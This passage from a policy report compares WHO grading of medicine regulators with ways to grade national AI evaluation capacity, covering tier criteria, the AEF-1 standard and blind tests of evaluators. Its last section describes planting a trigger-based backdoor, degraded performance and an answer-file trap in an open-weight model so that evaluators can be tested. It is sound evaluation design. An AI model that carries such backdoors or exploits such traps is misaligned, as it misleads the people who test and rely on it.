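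For a fair test, researchers would buy the same medicines in the same way in several countries, from ordinary pharmacies and market stalls, and repeat the purchases after some of the regulators had moved up a level. If quality failures fell faster in those countries than in similar ones that stayed at level 1, the levels would be measuring something that matters to patients. Such surveys are expensive, but WHO and its donors already pay for medicine surveys and regulatory assessments, so planning the two together would cost less than starting from nothing.

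Repeat assessments can at least show whether a regulator keeps its procedures going. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, first reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, and WHO confirmed that it still held that level as of 18 August 2026, according to SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026). It is now aiming for level 4. Tanzania and India have kept their levels too. These results suggest that the systems kept working after the assessors left, which the European auditors could not establish for much of the nuclear aid. But three successes are a small sample, and they would be more reassuring if WHO also published cases in which a regulator had lost its level.

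### Fees and donors

The regulators in the comparison of six depend less on foreign aid for their daily work than their poverty might suggest. Zimbabwe's regulator is funded entirely by fees. The government provides 12% of the regulator's income in Tanzania, 22% in Ghana and Nigeria, and 70% in South Africa. Fees are the other main source. These figures don't separate out donor grants, so they don't show exactly how much outside money each regulator receives.

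Fees also carry a risk, because the companies that pay them want approvals. But a company that wants to sell in Zimbabwe can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, whereas a private AI testing firm's customer can switch to another firm. Zimbabwe's slow reviews also suggest that depending entirely on fees has not made the agency eager to please applicants.

Donors are more important for activities outside a regulator's daily work. Between 2018 and 2024, capacity-building schemes supported at least 673 staff from 39 countries in WHO's African region, an average of about 17 people per country. Regional joint assessments depend on donors much more, and WHO's regional office reports that this dependence has already made the assessments irregular. It also lists inadequate national funding for strengthening regulators among the main problems.

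The African Medicines Agency, which began full operations in October 2025, is also likely to be exposed to cuts in aid. It is meant to align the continent's rules and support joint work, and Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that it will need $100 million for its first five years. Health aid has fallen, and the United States has withdrawn from much of its development work. In August 2026, African health ministers endorsed a strategy to 2035 that calls for more joint assessments, shared inspections and reliance, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. Donors have funded these activities least reliably.

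A regulator that receives many applications, like Ghana's or Tanzania's, could probably keep operating if aid were cut, though with less training. A country with a small market collects few fees and can't employ a specialist for every kind of product, so it would lose the most if joint assessments stopped. An AI safety institute is in a weaker position than either because no company has to apply to it for approval and pay a fee.

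## Scales for grading a country's AI evaluation capacity

No organisation grades countries' ability to test AI systems the way WHO grades their oversight of medicines. The closest equivalent is a November 2026 report that sorts 24 countries into tiers by their laws, institutions and published work on AI risk. A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a single independent evaluation.

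### Tiers from S to D

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing, gives each country a tier from S (the best) to D on each of 22 indicators, but no overall grade. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. For each country, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped by indicator, using public sources such as laws, official announcements and code repositories, with a cut-off date of 31 August 2026.

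A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, regardless of its total number of yes answers. The table gives the conditions for the three indicators closest to testing. A system test here means a test of a whole application or agent.

| Tier | Safety research | Benchmarks and datasets | Red teaming and system tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A national research body or programme, dedicated funding, an official risk framework and an official research report since 2024 | A benchmark and a dataset, both maintained and in use abroad, plus joint tests or an official testing platform | Published red-team results, published system tests and arrangements for assessment before release |
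| A | A national body or programme and a report, plus funding or a framework | A maintained benchmark or dataset, plus joint tests, a platform or use abroad | Published red-team results and system tests, or system tests plus pre-release assessment and official guidance |
| B | Any one of a national body or programme, a framework or a report | A benchmark or dataset, plus maintenance, joint tests, a platform or use abroad | Published red-team results, or pre-release assessment plus system tests or guidance |
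| C | Research by domestic institutions, or a part in international research or joint tests | A benchmark, a dataset or a platform | Pre-release assessment, system tests or guidance |
| D | None of these | None of these | None of these |

Very few of the 24 countries host a frontier developer, so the results mostly describe countries without one. Nearly half of the countries reached tier S or A for safety research, fewer than 40% for red teaming, and about a fifth for controls on deployment, where tier A requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. About two-thirds reached S or A for setting standards and more than half for taking part in international bodies, which countries have evidently found easier than testing models or restricting their use.

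The thirteen high-income countries did better overall than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, had about the same overall readiness as the poorest group, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The poorest group was weaker in technical safety and evaluation, but it has only three countries, so one of them could account for much of the difference.

Under these criteria, Singapore's institute, government grant and published test reports are enough for at least tier A in safety research. Its published results for named models and for agents are enough for at least tier A in red teaming. Kenya is not among the 24 countries, but it would also have a fair claim to tier A in red teaming because its staff co-authored published results on both models and agents. The criteria don't require a country to have run the tests itself, and there is no record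 that Kenya ran any.

A country can also reach tier B in safety research by founding a national research body, even if the body has no staff. A country without such a body, whose universities publish good research and join international tests, gets tier C. However, the World Internet Conference counts only tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", so institutes without staff do not inflate the headline percentages. For the indicators about implementation, it also requires a record of enforcement, exercises or incident handling, not just a new rule.

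The more serious gap is that none of the 130 questions covers evaluators' access to models, their number or their computing power. On 31 August 2026, Britain would have been in at least tier A for red teaming, or tier S if the researchers counted voluntary arrangements for testing before release. The interruption to Britain's access began the next day and ended before the tiers came out, but an assessment in mid-September would have given Britain the same tier.

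The World Internet Conference warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking, and says that "no" means only that its researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. A government with a poor website will therefore look less prepared than it is. There are also conflicts of interest, since the Beijing institute helped to grade China, and the listed contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which develop models. Publishing the criteria in full was a good safeguard, because anyone who doubts a tier can look for the law or report that should support it. The researchers also recorded a source for each of their 3,120 judgements (130 questions for each of 24 countries), and outsiders could check the judgements much faster if they had those records.

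### Minimum conditions for one evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, released the AEF-1 standard in late 2025. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the speakers at the launch included Conrad Stosz and staff from METR, RAND and SecureBio. Stosz is the standard's first author and a former acting director of the American government's testing centre.

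Adan and colleagues summarise what an evaluator needs. It must at least be free to put any query to the model, and ideally it has access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. It has to describe its methods openly.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it meets these conditions. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters and tells readers which versions it got. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. Developers see its report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove an unfavourable finding. SecureBio tells readers if a removal affects the conclusions.

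These conditions would have exposed weaknesses that the tiers miss. Kenya's part in the joint tests would fail at least one of them, because Singapore controlled the scoring. Adan and colleagues could apply the standard to eight African evaluations, and none documented all the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would, and that most of the organisations that drafted the standard already had the necessary infrastructure. A test with too few queries is unreliable wherever it is run, so these findings don't justify lowering the standard. But when a poor institute fails to meet it, the cause may be its funding or its host's terms rather than the skill of its staff.

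An outsider may also find it hard to check whether an evaluation met the conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025), which argues for a standard reporting format, reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

AEF-1's main limitation as a measure of national capacity is that it applies to one evaluation at a time. An institute could meet every condition and then lose its access, its grant or its only experienced tester within months. A government could also hire an American non-profit to carry out an evaluation that meets the standard, and still be no more able to test the next model itself. The standard is meant to show whether readers can trust a particular result, so neither case is a fault in it. A donor could still use it to learn something about a country's capacity by checking two evaluations that the country's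 own staff carried out a year apart.

### An invented country at 98.9%

Neither tool combines its parts into a national level. WHO does this for medicines regulators by giving a country the level of its weakest function. The following invented example applies that rule to AI evaluation.

Suppose the scale has five functions: access to models, test design, running tests, secure operation and acting on results. Each function has eight basic items (level 1 or 2) and ten level 3 items, which makes 90 items in all. A country has 89 of them fully in place and lacks only a renewable right to query models, a basic item in the access function.

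If that right is absent, the access function is at level 1, because level 2 allows no absent basic items. The country is then also at level 1, even though its other four functions are at level 3 and 98.9% of its items are complete. If the country has begun to negotiate the right, the item counts as incomplete and scores 0.25. Level 2 allows one incomplete item among a function's eight basic ones, and one out of all 40 is also within the national limit, so the access function and the country both reach level 2.

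A second invented country has all 40 basic items in place, but it has only just started work on four of the level 3 items, each in a different function. Under WHO's rule, this country is still at level 3 as long as it has a plan to finish those four items.

| Invented country | Items fully in place | Percentage score | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country, right to query models absent | 89 of 90 | 98.9% | 1 |
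| First country, right under negotiation | 89 of 90 | 99.2% | 2 |
| Second country, four level 3 items just begun | 86 of 90 | 96.7% | 3 |

The country with the lowest percentage has the highest level. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the missing right matters, which the percentages don't measure because they weight every item equally.

### Should the weakest function decide?

The case for the rule is that these functions can't replace one another. In September 2026 Britain had more than 100 technical staff and excellent testing software, but it could not test Mythos 5.1. An average would have given it a very high score. The low level would be more useful to a minister who wants to know whether the national institute can assess the next dangerous model. The rule would also make it harder for donors to keep funding what is easiest to supply, because another training course would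 not raise the level of a country that lacks access.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) describes a similar scale within AI, though it grades organisations rather than countries. The scale is for organisations whose AI systems control physical equipment. It scores them from 0 to 4 on five dimensions and assigns one of five maturity levels. An unresolved failure to meet the requirements limits the level an organisation can reach, however good its other scores are.

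The case against the rule is that a government can't grant itself access to a closed model. That decision belongs to a foreign company and sometimes to that company's government. By contrast, a government can pass a medicines law it lacks or separate its regulator from a vaccine factory. Under a strict version of the rule, Britain would have dropped to level 1 in September and recovered in October without hiring or losing any testers.

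This would also give developers influence over the grade. If a country needs Anthropic's or OpenAI's agreement to reach level 3, and its ministers have promised voters or donors that it will, its institute has one more reason not to publish a finding that annoys either company. WHO's grading of drug regulators has less of this problem, because no drug company can lower a regulator's level by ending a contract.

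The scale might also group too many countries at the bottom. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's evaluation body could act on its own findings, so the "acting on results" requirement could keep most other countries at level 1 even if they all had access. If Britain, Singapore and a country with no institute shared a level, the scale would be of little use to anyone choosing a partner.

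How many countries have the missing item depends on how the assessors define it. If the right to query a capable model is enough, nearly every country already has it, because it can download an open-weight model that nobody can take back. If the item requires access to unreleased closed models, hardly any country has it on terms that the developer can't end. A reasonable solution is to grade countries for a stated purpose, as WHO does when it assesses a regulator for vaccines only. A country that wants to check the chatbots its banks use doesn't need pre-release access and could reach level 3 for deployed systems. Anyone quoting that level would have to state its scope. Otherwise it would mislead people, as India's level for vaccines could have misled buyers of Indian cough syrup.

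For frontier models, it would be better to apply the weakest-function rule only to the functions a country controls and to report access separately. The access entry could list which developers' models the institute can test, how deeply, until when, and who can end the arrangement. Readers would then see that Britain is very good at testing but has insecure access, which a single level cannot show.

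### What a scale would need first

An assessor can't mark a test as competent until people agree on what a competent test is. Agreement has begun on the simpler kinds of evaluation. The international network finished its first guide, on automated tests of language models, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI reports that members there were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents. It also reports that earlier discussions hadn't settled which measures evaluators with limited money should put first, or how flexible a standard report template should be. In August 2026, the US standards institute NIST was still asking for comments on its own evaluation framework, in a request that covered agents as well as older kinds of AI (ANSI, 2026).

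The choice of standard is also partly political. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of its efforts and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is legitimate, and American methods may well be the best available, but a country graded against the consensus would want to know that it could disagree with an American method without losing a level.

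Finding independent assessors is harder than writing the standard. WHO can staff a team from dozens of established regulators and bar anyone who has advised the country under review. In AI, the obvious candidates work for the network's ten members, which have trained and tested together since 2024. Many other candidates work for private testing firms that might want contracts from the institutes they grade.

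If each assessment took six people two weeks, including preparation, assessing 22 countries once would take 264 person-weeks. Split among ten institutes, that is about six months of one employee's time at each. Finding six people with the right skills and no ties to the country would be much harder than finding the time, especially where the country has received all its training from Britain or Singapore.

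*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body for the European Union that could be adapted to this purpose. It would update the standards regularly, approve outside evaluators, review their fitness periodically and audit their methods and results. The proposal models its supervision of evaluators on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. An assessor whom the country pays directly has a reason to be generous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating payment from evaluation for organisations that verify companies' AI systems, by collecting money into a fund and allocating it to qualified bodies. A similar fund could pay the assessors of national institutes.

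Even independent assessors would need to agree on a grade. *CEDAR-42001* includes all 159 questions and its scoring software, so anyone can reproduce the calculation from the published answers. According to its documentation, this doesn't test whether a second assessor would have given the same answers. A national scale would need a trial in which two teams grade the same institute separately, before the result matters to any minister.

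The items must also remain useful when models change. OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations put a question to a model and judged its answer, which misses much of what an agent can do. An item such as "has a tested set of questions on fraud" could therefore be out of date even if a country fully meets it. The World Internet Conference's scale has this weakness, because a red-team result from January 2024 still counted in August 2026, when the tested model might no longer be on sale.

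A better item would describe what the institute does with whatever model is current. For instance, it might require the institute to have tested a leading model within two months of its release, in a language the country's citizens speak, and to have kept logs that let others repeat the work. The standard would then keep up with the technology without anyone rewriting the scale. Law, independence and publication rights change more slowly, so assessors could check those items every few years, as WHO does, and the technical items every year. The level would need an expiry date, since a technical score from before the spread of AI agents is weak evidence that an institute can test one safely.

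### Blind tests of a known model

Most of these items are indirect evidence of skill. A direct check would be to give several institutes the same model, without telling them which it is, and compare their results with reference results the organisers had already established. Testing laboratories in other fields routinely take part in such checks, using samples whose contents only the organiser knows. In AI, the existing blind tests check models. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, for example, runs volunteers' models on data that the developers have not seen. No government appears to have used a blind test to check evaluators.

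An organiser could start with an open-weight model and change it in a known way. It might train the model to give unsafe answers whenever a request mentions mobile money, or compress the model so that it performs worse at mathematics. It could also plant a common trap, such as an answer file left in the test environment. Each institute would get the same budget and a month to report what the model can do, how often it behaves unsafely and how certain the staff are. Experienced teams would measure the same things beforehand and would have to agree on the results.

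Some months later, the institute would evaluate the same model again, under a different label and among several new models. A very different result could mean that the institute's method is unstable or that the one person who knew how to use it has left, and a training certificate would not show either problem.

To score the exercise fairly, the organisers should tell institutes when a result is out of line and give them a second attempt. In the network's 2024 pilot, Singapore's first maths score was well below the American one, but its staff were able to find the cause. A strict examiner would have failed one of the most capable institutes in the world on that first score. The pilot's reading scores still differed after debugging because the teams had chosen different instructions. The organisers would therefore have to prescribe the method when they want to know whether an institute can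 run a test, and leave it open when they want to know whether it can design one.

Chance also limits how precise the comparison can be. If a model behaves unsafely half the time, a test with 1,000 independent prompts will usually come within about 3 percentage points of the true rate. In Kiswahili, Kenya's staff graded thirteen fraud tasks with hidden instructions, and at the same rate the margin for a test of that size is about 27 points. Failing an institute over a difference that small samples can produce by chance would be worse than not testing it.

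The organisers would also need to keep their questions secret, which is easier with open-weight models because each institute can run them on its own machines. Testing a closed model through its developer's service gives the developer the questions in readable form, according to a technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and colleagues, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. To deal with this problem, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. The organisers of a blind exercise could do the same to find out whether institutes had already seen the questions.

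Such an exercise would cost little because the model is free, the computers can be rented, and a few experienced teams could prepare one exercise for dozens of institutes. It would be particularly useful to a country like Kenya, which could use it to show that it can run a test, rather than wait for a larger institute to give it that role. The exercise would cover only two of the five functions in the invented scale, test design and running tests, and part of a third if the organisers watch how safely the staff contain an agent. An assessor would still have to read contracts and laws to grade access and the power to act.
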